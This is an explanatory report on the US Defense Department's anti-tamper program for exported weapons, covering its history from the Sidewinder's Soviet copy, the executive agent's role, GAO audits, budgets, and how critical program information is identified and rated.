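# The US Defense Department's Anti-Tamper Program for Exported Weapons

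## Why weapons sold abroad carry anti-tamper protection

Anti-tamper is engineering that the US Department of Defense puts into some of its weapons so that anyone who gets hold of one cannot easily figure out how it works, copy it or change it. Measures include encrypting software and coating microchips so that they are very hard to dissect without wrecking them. The department issued its first anti-tamper policy in 1999, and the Air Force has led the work for the whole department since 2001.

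Exported weapons are the hardest to protect from tampering. A military base has guards, and a computer network has an administrator who can notice an intruder and cut the connection, but a missile in a foreign depot has no such protection under US control. The buyer owns the missile and may keep it for thirty years. The buyer's engineers can X-ray the casing, saw it open and try to read the memory chips, and if they ruin one missile they can start on another. Someone else may also get the missile if the buyer's government falls or its army abandons equipment in retreat. US forces lose weapons too, so the Defense Department also protects weapons it never sells, but with an export it knows from the start that others will hold the hardware.

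### What the protection is for

The Department of Defense's governing policy, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (Directive 5200.47E, 2015), defines anti-tamper as "systems engineering activities intended to prevent or delay exploitation of CPI". CPI, or critical program information, is anything in a weapon that gives US forces a technical advantage they would lose if an adversary learned of it. It can be a component or a material as well as data or code. The engineering should impede "countermeasure development, unintended technology transfer, or alteration of a system due to reverse engineering". Reverse engineering means working out how a system functions by examining the finished product.

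That definition lists countermeasures first, and they require the least from an adversary, who only has to learn enough to defeat the weapon, not enough to build one. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999), the fullest early public account of anti-tamper, opens with a fictional example. It was written by an Air Force officer who had recently served on the Pentagon's acquisition staff and an analyst who worked on anti-tamper. In the example, an unmanned aircraft comes down in enemy territory, probably because of engine failure, and a new air-to-air missile lies undamaged beside it. Special algorithms in the missile's processor let it overcome the enemy's jamming. If the enemy extracts that software, he can reprogram his jammers, and every missile of that type loses its advantage, including those still in American stockpiles.

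"Unintended technology transfer" means copying all or part of a weapon. The holder may build his own version, use an idea from it in a different weapon, or pass what he has learned to a third country. Copying a weapon requires an industry that can build it. Huber and Scott's oldest example dates from 1915, when a German pilot got lost in bad weather and came down behind French lines. His aircraft had Anthony Fokker's new gear for firing a machine gun through the spinning propeller. The Allies copied the gear and then improved it.

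The person with the most to gain from altering a weapon is often its legitimate buyer, who may want to remove a restriction or make the weapon work with equipment the seller never approved. Cain's master's thesis, *Anti-Tamper Technology* (2013), quotes a trade journalist's report of remarks by Tim Teitelbaum, the head of a software company in the field. Teitelbaum spoke of hidden code that could disable exported weapons after a hostile change of regime, and said that US officials did not want buyers to deactivate it. This third-hand account from a vendor is weak evidence that any particular weapon contains such code, but it shows why a seller might fear alteration even by a friendly customer.

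The Department of Defense applies the policy to all exports of weapons containing CPI, regardless of who signs the contract. In a foreign military sale, the buyer's government contracts with the US government, and the Pentagon runs the transaction. In a direct commercial sale, the manufacturer deals directly with the foreign buyer under a US export licence. The directive also covers transfers of surplus American equipment, joint weapons development programs with allies, and any other export.

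The department says anti-tamper protection both safeguards sensitive components and supports sales. Without it, an official worried about a sensitive component can refuse the sale or offer the buyer a lesser model. Protecting the component gives the official the further option of selling the original model. Huber and Scott report that several weapon programs had adopted anti-tamper techniques by 1999 and found it easier to get permission to sell to allies, though they do not name the programs.

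### The Sidewinder and its Soviet copy

The standard example of what can go wrong is the AIM-9 Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile. Navy engineers at China Lake in California developed it in the early 1950s on a small budget. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) recounts that they kept it no larger than an existing five-inch rocket and built most of it from parts the Navy already had or could adapt. Its low cost and simplicity later made it attractive to copy.

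In the late summer of 1958, Communist Chinese forces were shelling islands that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held just off the mainland. The Nationalists' American F-86 fighters could not climb as high or fly as fast as the mainland's Soviet-designed MiG-17s, and often failed to get within gun range. The United States therefore rushed Sidewinder missiles to Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. In their first battle that September, the missiles brought down at least four MiGs, whose pilots did not know such a weapon existed. Young dates the battle to 22 September; other accounts put it two days later.

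Within a few years the Soviet Union had its own version of the Sidewinder, the K-13, which NATO called the AA-2 Atoll. It was almost certainly a copy. Huber and Scott, Young and Cain all call it one, and Western examiners reportedly found that they could swap parts between the two missiles. It is less clear how Soviet engineers got the design.

In the best-known version of the story, a Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 but failed to explode, and the pilot flew home with the missile stuck in his aircraft. Cain tells it this way but wrongly places the fight over Vietnam, and has the missile reach the Soviet Union quickly. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remembered a long wait. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday quote him and his son in *Maoism Goes Global*, a chapter of their much-disputed biography of Mao Zedong. By that account, the Chinese handed over the missile only after February 1959, when Khrushchev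 withheld the instructions for the R-12, a ballistic missile whose technology Moscow was sharing with them. The Sidewinder had been taken apart and its guidance system was missing, which Khrushchev wrote that he found insulting. His memoir is first-hand evidence that China had a Sidewinder and gave it up under pressure, although he wrote it years later and with a grievance. The detail of the missile stuck in the fuselage comes from less reliable retellings.

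Young points to espionage instead. He writes, based on Ron Westrum's history of the missile, that the North Vietnamese air force later knew the Sidewinder's full specifications through Russian spying. Westrum suggests the spy was Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who worked for Moscow. Both stories may be true. If the captured missile did arrive without its guidance system, stolen documents would have been especially useful, but that is a guess.

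The Soviet Union gained technical knowledge from the Sidewinder as well as a missile to copy. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at the design bureau that produced the K-13, compared the Sidewinder to "a university offering a course in missile construction technology", as quoted by Cain. Moscow also supplied the copy to its own clients. In August 1981, by Young's account, a Libyan pilot fired a K-13 at a US Navy fighter over the Gulf of Sidra and missed. American pilots were now threatened by a copy of a missile that the United States had provided for an ally's war twenty-three years earlier.

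The effect of the loss in combat is harder to measure. Young puts the Sidewinder's kill rate at about 60 percent over the Taiwan Strait and at only 10 to 15 percent by the end of the first long bombing campaign against North Vietnam in 1968. Part of the drop may be due to an adversary who knew the missile's limits. Young also blames hot, humid air, ground heat that interfered with the seeker, rough handling by loading crews, and pilots who fired from positions where the missile could not work. No one can separate these causes now. Today's anti-tamper methods would not have helped much, because the Sidewinder of 1958 had no software to encrypt and its secret was a clever arrangement of parts that anyone could see by opening the missile with a screwdriver.

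### Why the policy came in the 1990s

Forty years passed between the Sidewinder's capture and the first anti-tamper policy. Huber and Scott attribute the timing to several changes after the Cold War, the first of which was financial. The US government had once been fairly reluctant to sell its newest equipment, but by the late 1990s it encouraged such sales, partly because longer production runs lowered the unit price for US forces too. The Defense Department also wanted foreign partners involved in its programs from the first statement of requirements through to maintenance, which gave more people access to the designs.

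American forces deployed abroad far more often after the Cold War than during it, and some of their equipment would inevitably fall into other hands. Huber and Scott cite Captain Scott O'Grady, whose aircraft was shot down over Bosnia in 1995. They argue that a crash does not reliably destroy sensitive technology, so the department must usually assume that an adversary can study any lost equipment. Espionage also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it came from more sources.

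These reasons are plausible, but Huber and Scott give no figures for exports, deployments or losses to support them. They were also advocates, and they end their article by urging program managers to act. Their account of the gap in policy is more reliable because they could observe it as insiders. Program managers, the officials responsible for a weapon's cost, schedule and performance, already had instructions in a 1994 manual to protect essential technology throughout a weapon's life. They generally took this to mean guarding information while the weapon was in development and first entering service. They had almost no written instructions to design the weapon itself to resist someone taking it apart to study it, so few of them did.

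In February 1999 Jacques Gansler, the department's acquisition chief, signed a memorandum that began to close the gap. It set up a team to draft a policy and ordered a review of how far existing weapon programs used anti-tamper. The department's reference list dates the memorandum to 4 February; Huber and Scott's article gives both 4 and 11 February. A second memorandum, on implementing anti-tamper, followed on 5 January 2001. That year the Air Force became the executive agent, the Pentagon's term for an official or service that carries out a task for the whole department. Directive 5200.47E replaced both memoranda on 4 September 2015 and named the Secretary of the Air Force as executive agent, with powers over guidance and export checks. Its latest amendment, in December 2020, moved responsibility for the document to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

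Cain links the memoranda to the forced landing of a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft on the Chinese island of Hainan in April 2001. Both memoranda came out before the landing, so the incident may have added urgency to the policy but cannot have started it.

### Delay as the goal

On the program's website, the Department of Defense describes its aim as preventing "and/or" delaying exploitation and adding longevity to critical program information (CPI). It does not promise to keep a determined adversary out for good. The department lists four approaches: deterring tampering, impeding it so that it takes longer, detecting it when it occurs, and responding with some action or penalty, such as erasing the cryptographic keys needed to read the software.

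According to an earlier version of the website, which Cain quotes, anti-tamper should make exploitation so slow, costly and difficult that, even if it succeeds, the United States will already have replaced the technology with the next generation. Huber and Scott wrote in 1999 that "No AT technique is fool-proof", so they recommended several overlapping layers.

On this view, protection succeeds if the secret loses its value before an adversary can extract it. Huber and Scott give the example of a custom microchip that commercial chips will overtake within three to five years. Heavy spending to protect it makes little sense, because an adversary will soon be able to buy something as good. Protection makes more sense for software that must stay secret for the life of a missile, since stronger encryption can take longer to break than the missile is expected to stay in service.

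The Sidewinder's later history gives this reasoning some support. American engineers stayed ahead by improving the missile after they lost control of the first model. By 1982, Young writes, the AIM-9L version so outclassed the K-13, a copy of the early Sidewinder, that Syrian pilots armed with the K-13 were helpless against Israeli pilots armed with the AIM-9L.

An older weapon's secrets can remain valuable after a newer version enters service. Soon after the 1958 fighting, Time magazine reported that the Sidewinders supplied to Taiwan were an early model whose general design, with improvements, was still in use. Supplying the older version had therefore exposed much of the current one. Exported weapons also stay in service for decades, often alongside American weapons that share their parts. Each additional year in a foreign depot gives an adversary more time to study them while their built-in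 protection ages.

### What outsiders can and cannot know

Open sources do not show whether the protection in any given weapon lasts long enough. Huber and Scott explain that US officials acknowledge that weapons contain anti-tamper measures but say nothing about the details. They withhold the details because many techniques are much easier to defeat once an adversary knows which one guards a particular component. The 2015 directive makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for maintaining the guidance on what must stay classified, under the direction of the office that oversees the department's most restricted programs.

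Outsiders can read the policy, the assignment of duties, generic descriptions of techniques and some audits, but they cannot learn which measures protect which missile, how long the government's own testers took to break them, or whether a foreign laboratory has done so. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Everyone can see a copied missile under the wing of a foreign fighter, but outsiders don't see a laboratory give up, or succeed and quietly adjust its country's jammers, as the enemy in Huber and Scott's story would have done. A lack of known breaches is therefore poor evidence that the protection works.

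## The executive agent and who decides what

Several offices share control of anti-tamper protection. Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E puts an under secretary in charge of policy and makes the Secretary of the Air Force the executive agent under that official. The military services and defense agencies design the protection and build it into their own weapons. Other offices have a say on encryption, intelligence and stealth.

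### The division of powers

The directive assigns the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics to oversee the executive agent, set anti-tamper policy and approve the strategy for developing new techniques. The Pentagon replaced that post with two new ones in 2018. In December 2020, on the authority of a staff email sent five days earlier, it transferred the directive to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering but did not rewrite the list of duties. Research and engineering presumably inherited the oversight along with the directive.

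The Secretary of the Air Force delegates the executive agent's work. *Protect your Program's Secrets*, an undated Air Force article by Horgan, names Kevin Kirk, an official in the Air Force's acquisition secretariat, as the executive agent. A program office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio supports the agent, who writes guidance for all the services, trains acquisition staff and specifies the intelligence the program needs.

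The agent also compares the services' anti-tamper plans to see whether the same technology gets equivalent protection in every weapon that contains it, which the Pentagon calls horizontal protection. If the agent finds a gap, it informs a committee on stealth technology and also the weapon's milestone decision authority, the official who approves moving a program from one development phase to the next. The directive does not authorize the agent to order a program manager to add protection.

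The services and agencies do most of the work. Each must set up an anti-tamper office, decide how much protection its weapons need, then design, build and test it. People from outside the weapon's program must evaluate the result, but they may belong to the same service. This is awkward for Air Force weapons, because the same secretary is responsible for designing the protection, having it evaluated and confirming that it is good enough for export.

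The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, recommends tools and offers expertise. In its regular cryptography reviews, it must also confirm that the strength of a weapon's encryption matches the weapon's required level of anti-tamper protection. Strong encryption is little use if someone can read the key off an unprotected chip. The Under Secretary for Intelligence collects and distributes intelligence for the program but has no approval role.

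The department has separate committees for stealth because it guards both the technology for hiding aircraft from radar and the technology for finding them. The under secretary who oversees anti-tamper chairs the senior one, the Executive Committee. The Director of Special Programs chairs a committee of the three military departments that confirms horizontal protection. The director also makes sure that the department's most secret programs use anti-tamper.

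### Who can stop an export

Under the directive, two officials have something close to a veto over the export of weapons containing critical program information. The Secretary of the Air Force must confirm that such a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before export. The Under Secretary for Policy, who handles export controls for the department, must have procedures to ensure the same thing. If either is not satisfied, the export should not go ahead. The directive does not specify who prevails if they disagree, or who may waive the requirement.

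The stealth Executive Committee has used its power over exports. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes two program managers who declared that their systems had no critical technologies and so did not need anti-tamper protection. The committee told both to reconsider, and one then began adding protection as a condition of export. But the committee reviewed only exports involving stealth technology, so it could not have caught the same mistake in a system without it, such as an ordinary radio.

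The National Security Agency's recommendations are advisory, and it has no separate role in approving exports. But the executive agent must work with the NSA to confirm that a weapon's encryption matches its anti-tamper protection, and would find it difficult to clear a weapon whose encryption the NSA had rejected.

The agent therefore has more power over weapons meant for export, which need its confirmation, than over those that stay in American hands, where it can only report a problem to someone else. A program manager who expects no foreign sales has less reason to worry about the agent and may put off protection until a buyer appears. In 2004, GAO described one program that had a temporary waiver from the policy and planned to add anti-tamper measures only if the system was approved for export.

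### Two audits and a very small office

Much of what outsiders know about how these arrangements worked in practice comes from two GAO reviews that the Senate required. For the 2004 report, GAO gathered data and interviewed officials from 17 programs in 2003. Twelve had reported critical technologies, the older term for what a program had to identify before considering anti-tamper. GAO studied six in depth.

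For the second report, *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), GAO interviewed officials from 14 program offices. It held structured interviews with seven that were considering or using anti-tamper. The other seven were not on any official list of such programs, and GAO asked them what they thought of the policy.

GAO picked programs for variety, not at random, so its findings show that problems existed but not how common they were. The department acknowledged that some of the data behind the 2004 report was incomplete, and GAO did not check it independently. In 2008 GAO withheld the programs' names because of classification. It also did not evaluate whether any program had enough protection, so the reviews are better evidence about management than about the strength of the protection.

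In 2004 the executive agent had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year to carry out the anti-tamper policy across the department and manage research at the Air Force's laboratory. Each service had an official as its anti-tamper contact, but these officials also had other duties.

Neither they nor the agent knew which programs had identified critical technologies or applied protection. The department had tried to find out in 2001, but some programs sent no data and nobody verified what the others sent. According to one military official, a program office that decided it had no critical technologies did not need its service contact to agree. By 2008, when the agent had four staff, program managers were supposed to ask their service's anti-tamper office or the agent to agree with such a decision.

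The Pentagon agreed that the agent was short of money. In an October 2003 letter replying to GAO's draft, it wrote that the funding covered "only [...] the most basic research, development, and implementation". The services had to pay to protect particular weapons and test that protection. The 2015 directive put the agent in charge of managing resources for independent evaluations, so some of the testing cost may have moved to the agent.

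The program's budget later grew faster than planned. The U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2006), a budget document, shows $7.3 million for fiscal year 2005 and plans for about $8 million a year until 2011. The budget instead reached $20.4 million in 2009 and $45.8 million in 2010, according to the Air Force's 2010 and 2011 editions, respectively. The growth came after GAO's second review, but the timing alone does not prove that GAO caused it.

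### The dispute over department-wide direction

GAO and the Pentagon first disagreed over who should check the program managers' judgment. In 2004 GAO recommended that technical experts review every program's choice of critical technologies, because one service might protect a component that another left unprotected. The Pentagon accepted that the services were inconsistent but offered instead to standardize how programs identified critical technologies. GAO welcomed this but kept its recommendation, arguing that only a central review could catch the differences.

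By 2008 GAO had a broader complaint, that the department had announced its anti-tamper policy in memorandums but had never issued a formal directive or instruction on how to carry it out. A general instruction on buying weapons mentioned anti-tamper without explaining what to do. One service's anti-tamper contact told GAO that program managers might disregard the memorandums because they were so broad. Some officials said that reviewers did not always ask about anti-tamper when a program came up for approval. The agent's office told GAO that department-wide direction would give the policy more weight.

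Without common rules, the services and agencies developed their own tools, which others were free to ignore. The Missile Defense Agency wrote a model for judging how much protection a technology needed, but the executive agent and the services found it too long and complex. The Navy set up a database of what each program considered critical, and the Army contributed to it. The Missile Defense Agency did not, because its information was too highly classified for the system, and its contact said it would not take part unless the department required everyone to. The Air Force, the department's executive agent, was not contributing either, because some of its commands had yet to consent.

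GAO recommended formal direction explaining how to carry out the policy and defining its main terms, which the services were using differently. It wanted the under secretary for acquisition, who was responsible for anti-tamper policy, to issue the direction or at least help write it.

The Pentagon refused in a letter dated 20 December 2007, arguing that the Under Secretary for Intelligence was already updating a related directive on protecting weapon programs. The executive agent had proposed adding a rule that programs must use anti-tamper for critical technologies unless the milestone decision authority waived the requirement in writing. Once the update was published, the department would revise a manual to explain how to apply the rule.

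GAO answered that program managers needed direction immediately and that the Defense Department had given no date for finishing the update. The department said it had been working on the new instruction since 1999. GAO suggested interim measures if the delays continued.

GAO was right to worry about delay. Directive 5200.47E came more than seven and a half years after the second review. GAO appears to have stopped pressing the point by then, since its web page for *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) marks the recommendation "Closed – Implemented". The page explains that the department was developing a manual and expected to finish it by October 2013. GAO therefore closed the recommendation before the manual was finished, and the 2015 directive does not list the manual among its references.

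The directive met much of GAO's request. It applies to the whole department, gives each office named duties and puts the under secretary for acquisition in charge. It also has the agent compare anti-tamper plans across the services, which is close to the central review that the Pentagon resisted in 2004. But if a program manager wrongly decides that a weapon contains nothing critical, there may be no plan to compare, and the mistake will then be caught only if someone questions that decision.

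The directive is weaker on what program managers have to do. It calls for anti-tamper "when warranted", which leaves more room for judgment than the agent's 2007 proposal for a rule with written waivers. It refers to a separate instruction for the definition of critical program information, drops the term "critical technology", and leaves the practical detail to the agent's guidance.

In its 2007 letter, the Pentagon described the agent's main guidelines, then in draft, as a classified document meant to help programs estimate how much protection they needed and what it would cost. According to GAO's web page, the department later issued anti-tamper guidelines and created a two-day course. The guidelines may well resolve GAO's complaint, but outsiders cannot read them to check. Both GAO reviews predate the directive, so they provide no evidence on whether it changed what program managers do.

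### The directive and the budget in 2026

The division of powers has not formally changed since then. The Pentagon began calling itself the Department of War in official documents in late 2025 and has since reissued or amended some directives under that name. In August 2026 its official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2015 anti-tamper directive, with no amendment since 2020. The department replaced its general directive on executive agents in 2022 and the one on special access programs in 2024, but the anti-tamper directive still cites the old versions of both.

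Air Force leaders told lawmakers in 2026 that they want to bring all the department's acquisitions under new portfolio executives, Air Force Reserve Command reported. That might change the chain of command above the office at Wright-Patterson, even if the directive stays the same.

The executive agent's budget grew from $25.7 million in 2014 to $49.3 million in 2024, according to *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a page on HigherGov, a commercial site that summarizes defense budgets. The latest figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), its research budget published in April.

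| Anti-tamper budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agent (Air Force) | $65.4 million | $62.8 million | $130.6 million |
| Army | $7.3 million | $8.4 million | $6.6 million |
| Navy | $3.3 million | $3.4 million | $3.5 million |

The request would more than double the agent's budget in a year, while the Air Force's overall research budget would grow by about 30 percent. The April document lists amounts without explaining them. The increase could reflect more exports to check, new laboratory equipment or a large technology project.

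The agent's budget line pays for a laboratory, a library of techniques, training, and experts who review anti-tamper plans and evaluate the finished protection, according to HigherGov's summary. It also funds technology for the Air Force's own weapons. The Army's smaller line goes mainly to testing, according to HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Support*, which describes the Army office as the technical center for the department's anti-tamper program. If so, Army specialists may evaluate other services' weapons, which would ease the concern about the Air Force checking its own work. The Navy uses its line to develop secure processors and sensors for its weapons, according to HigherGov.

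These three lines do not include everything the department spends on anti-tamper. Most programs have to pay to protect their own weapons, and that money is mixed in with their other development and production costs.

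## Deciding which technology in a weapon to protect

Before a program spends money on anti-tamper protection, its manager has to decide which technologies in the weapon to protect. Engineers, security specialists and intelligence staff help draw up a list, and the milestone decision authority approves it as part of the weapon's overall protection plan. If they leave something off the list, it gets no anti-tamper protection, but protecting more than necessary takes money from something else.

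### The test for critical program information

The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), an instruction last amended in October 2020, sets the current test. It defines CPI as "U.S. capability elements that contribute to the warfighters' technical advantage" and that would undermine American military preeminence if compromised. An advanced component therefore qualifies only if its loss to an adversary would do real military harm. Despite its name, CPI is usually working technology rather than a document describing it.

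The definition also covers technology in a weapon's training and maintenance equipment. A simulator may run some of the same software as the missile it imitates, and so may a test set, the bench equipment technicians use to check that a missile works. If an adversary can get the shared software from the test set, protecting the missile does little to keep that software secret.

To find critical program information (CPI), program staff break the weapon down into the smallest parts they can and compare each one with a threshold. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) describes a threshold as a level of performance beyond anything on the commercial market or in adversaries' inventories. Someone must then judge whether a part that exceeds the threshold is CPI. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a Defense Acquisition University web page, gives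 other signs that a technology may be CPI. For example, another program may already have listed it, or the weapon may depend on an American technique that has no substitute.

The guidebook excludes much secret information from the definition, including target coordinates, system performance, known weaknesses, designs and manufacturing details. An adversary would want all of these, but they are not capabilities inside a captured weapon, and the ordinary rules on classified or controlled information can protect them. The guidebook also excludes cryptographic equipment and unmodified commercial products.

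A part isn't critical program information (CPI) just because the weapon can't work without it. The Pentagon calls such parts critical components and worries mainly about sabotage, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in them. An ordinary battery might be a critical component of a missile, but an adversary who took it apart would learn nothing useful.

### Rating consequence, exposure and threat

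Once the program has its list, it rates each item by consequence of compromise, exposure and threat.

Consequence is the tactical or strategic advantage the United States would lose, and the time and resources it would need to regain it. The consequence would be lower if engineers could restore the advantage with a quick software update than if they had to design a new radar.

Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will get hold of the equipment, mainly through export or loss in battle. According to DAU, the executive agent tells programs in its guidelines to assume by default that a weapon has the highest level of exposure, which is that of an exported weapon.

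Threat is how much foreign adversaries want the technology and how skilled they are at obtaining it. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses this threat. One of the reports that programs use covers factors country by country, including a country's technical competence, its desire for the technology and its ability to absorb what it learned.

According to DAU, the three ratings combine into a level of risk for each item, which determines how much protection the item needs. The program records the result in its anti-tamper plan. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023), a conference briefing by the Pentagon's director of systems security engineering and anti-tamper, gives a simpler account in which consequence sets the level of protection. The two accounts are compatible if most programs follow the default and rate exposure at the maximum. Exposure then wouldn't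 distinguish one item from another, so the level of protection would depend more on consequence. This explanation is an inference, because the detailed scales are in guidelines that the executive agent provides only on request.

### An invented missile, rated

The missile, its scores and the rule for combining them are invented for this example. Each factor gets a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high). An adversary needs both the hardware and the skill to exploit it, so the likelihood of compromise is the lower of the exposure and threat scores. Risk is consequence multiplied by likelihood. Technology with a risk of 6 or more gets strong protection, 3 to 5 gets moderate protection, and anything lower gets none.

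| Item | Consequence | Threat | Exposure, US use only | Risk, US use only | Exposure, exported | Risk, exported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker algorithm | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Modified commercial processor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Test set | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The seeker algorithm lets the missile ignore decoys. An enemy who understood the algorithm could design better decoys, and the United States would need years to develop a replacement. The algorithm needs strong protection even if the missile is never exported, because American forces may lose some of the missiles in combat.

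If the processor were an unmodified commercial product, it would not be CPI and nobody would rate it. If instead the contractor has modified it to outperform anything on the market, but expects ordinary chips to overtake it within three years, the consequence of losing it is low, and exporting the weapon doesn't change the result. The chip may still get a protective coating if it stores the seeker algorithm, but only to protect the algorithm.

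The test set holds a copy of the algorithm, so it has the same consequence score as the missile. If the test set stays in a guarded American depot, an adversary has little chance of getting it, and moderate protection is enough. Once it goes to a foreign buyer's maintenance depot along with the missiles, it needs as much protection as they do, which a manager who considered only the missile would miss.

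Under the executive agent's default, the program would start with the export scores for all three items, even without a foreign buyer, and would presumably have to justify using the lower scores. The default costs more for a weapon that is never exported, but it keeps managers from putting off protection until a buyer appears.

The scores also depend on judgment. If an intelligence analyst rated the threat to the exported algorithm at 1 instead of 3, the algorithm's risk score would fall from 9 to 3 and it would get only moderate protection.

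### Advantages too short-lived to protect

The processor's low score follows Huber and Scott's 1999 argument against spending heavily to protect a chip that the commercial market will soon overtake. They wanted programs to estimate how long an adversary would need to exploit a technology, what the United States would lose and what a replacement would cost, then compare these estimates with the cost of protection. Losing a technology might not matter much if the weapon's performance depends mostly on other things.

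They give the example of a program that could spend $10 million on anti-tamper and gain five years of protection. If its budget for research, development and testing is $50 million, the manager may reasonably doubt that five years is worth an extra 20 percent. The spending looks much more attractive in a program with a larger budget, where the same $10 million buys ten years. They write that the requirement for anti-tamper protection is not absolute and has to be weighed against cost, schedule and military usefulness.

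This reasoning works better against copying than against countermeasures. When faster chips go on sale, an adversary can build a missile computer as good as the American one, but buying those chips reveals nothing about how the American missile uses its own. If studying the old chip would help an enemy jam the missile, the secret stays valuable as long as the missile is in service. The program therefore needs to estimate when the knowledge will lose its value, which may be long after the component is outdated. Huber and Scott's method allows for this by having analysts consider exploitation to defeat a weapon as well as to copy or improve it.

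Forecasts about technology can also be wrong, so programs are supposed to repeat the assessment. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls for this when the weapon changes, when someone plans to export it, when its protection weakens, or when advances in the state of the art change the thresholds. An item that commercial products have matched should then come off the list.

It is not clear how often that happens. Woods acknowledged in 2023 that the 2015 instruction makes nobody responsible for removing CPI from the list or confirming that it still belongs there. Managers have some reason to leave an old item on the list, because removing it by mistake could be embarrassing, while continuing to protect it only costs money. *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022) summarized contractors' complaints about this expense as "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter", since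 money spent protecting old technology can't go toward new weapons. Woods gave no estimate of how much the Pentagon wastes this way.

### Lists that were too long, too short or too late

GAO's two reviews show how much program managers disagreed with intelligence specialists, and with each other, about which technologies were critical. In 2004 GAO reported that one manager had claimed a system contained 400 critical technologies, a list that an intelligence agency reduced to about 50. Another manager had counted an entire system as one critical technology, and the agency recommended dividing it into about 15.

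Both lists would have been hard to use, because a program can't protect each of 400 items well, and an engineer can't tell from "the whole system" which chip to coat or which code to encrypt. The agency's shorter lists also depended on judgment, and GAO does not report that anyone checked them independently.

Other managers listed too little technology as critical. Unclassified technology could also be critical, but one manager believed that the policy applied only to classified technology and so concluded that his program needed no protection. The Defense Intelligence Agency would assess a system independently if a manager asked, but many of the officials GAO interviewed didn't know that.

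Four years later, identifying critical technologies was still slow and uneven. GAO found that one Air Force program had tried several approaches over two years, including teams of experts, to produce its list. The Army had set up a research center to help its managers, but Army officials said the center's method led programs to identify too few critical technologies. Some offices relied on questions from a 1994 manual, which were so broad that the answers depended on who took part. The executive agent had made a searchable spreadsheet of critical technologies, but it drew on an older Pentagon list that was largely out of date.

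Program managers also had trouble finding out who might attack their weapons. Pentagon guidance advised them to request several threat assessments. One office did so, received some that contradicted each other, and had to decide which to believe. An official responsible for anti-tamper told GAO that other programs had the same problem, and that the assessments usually disagreed about how well a foreign country could reverse engineer American equipment. Underestimating the threat leaves a technology exposed, and overestimating it makes the program pay for more protection than it needs.

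Some programs had to wait a long time for an assessment. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that produced them completed none for about six months in 2006, and afterwards had the resources for fewer than before. One program office said its assessment took six to nine months. The agency gave waiting programs an earlier assessment if it had one, but it might not reflect what foreign laboratories could do by then. While they wait, engineers may have to settle a design before they know how skilled an attacker it must resist.

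GAO's evidence on threat intelligence is almost twenty years old and comes from a small number of programs. The problem may persist, since a lack of intelligence focused on CPI was among the industry complaints that Woods presented in 2022. But contractors are an interested party, and the briefing has no figures on waiting times, so it can't show whether the delays have become shorter or longer.

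### Protecting the same technology everywhere

An intelligence official told GAO that two services had used the same critical technology in different systems, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. The official thought an adversary who exploited the unprotected system could have learned enough to compromise both. The services eventually protected both systems, but the official warned that the same thing could happen again. In 2008 GAO found that one program had identified CPI in its system, while another service had found none in a similar system.

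Horizontal protection is meant to prevent this. It requires programs to agree on which technology is critical and to protect it equally. How they do so depends on where the technology came from.

If a program takes a component from another program, any critical program information (CPI) in that component is "inherited". The new program has to reassess how exposed the component will be and the consequence of losing it, then confirm that the existing protection is still adequate. Protection that was good enough for a radar part on an aircraft based in the United States may be too weak for the same part in an exported missile.

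If two programs separately develop similar technology, each has "organic" CPI, and they are supposed to negotiate. According to DAU, they should aim for a common level of risk but need not use identical protection. The invented missile and its test set, for example, could protect the seeker algorithm in different ways, as long as neither gives an attacker an easier route to it. If the programs can't agree, the executive agent may report the dispute to the same officials it alerts about other gaps in protection.

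Programs can only coordinate if they know about each other's technology. The Navy's early database was supposed to help, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency didn't contribute to it. Even with full participation, the database would have been confusing, because contributors defined "critical program information" differently. According to GAO, the executive agent included every critical technology, while the Army counted only those that were state of the art. The Navy used the term for software and listed hardware under "critical technologies". One joint program included companies' proprietary information.

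The Pentagon now has a department-wide Acquisition Security Database. The department's 2015 instruction requires the services and agencies to enter their critical program information (CPI) in it, check that the entries are correct, and consult it when comparing their protection with that of other programs. A separate guide lists examples of CPI so managers unfamiliar with a technology can see how others have classified it.

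Compulsory participation addresses the Navy database's most obvious weakness, but secrecy is a harder problem. The new database is on the Pentagon's network for Secret information, and users need a specific reason for access. The department's most restricted programs follow their own rules, which override the instruction. The Missile Defense Agency consulted the Navy's database but did not contribute to it, partly because of high classification, and some programs may be missing from the new database for the same reason. No public source gives the share of programs whose entries are complete.

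### The search for one definition

The Pentagon coined the term "critical program information" (CPI) in 1997 and has redefined it since, but it did not update every policy that used the old wording. Woods compared the competing definitions in 2022. The 2015 definition focuses on capability. An instruction on international transfers, issued in 2014, still used an older definition that was based on harm to a weapons program, such as a shorter useful life in combat, and also covered information about processes and applications. A 2013 instruction on special access programs, the department's most restricted projects, used another variant. A manufacturing process might therefore count as CPI for an official reviewing a technology transfer, but not for the engineer designing the weapon's anti-tamper protection.

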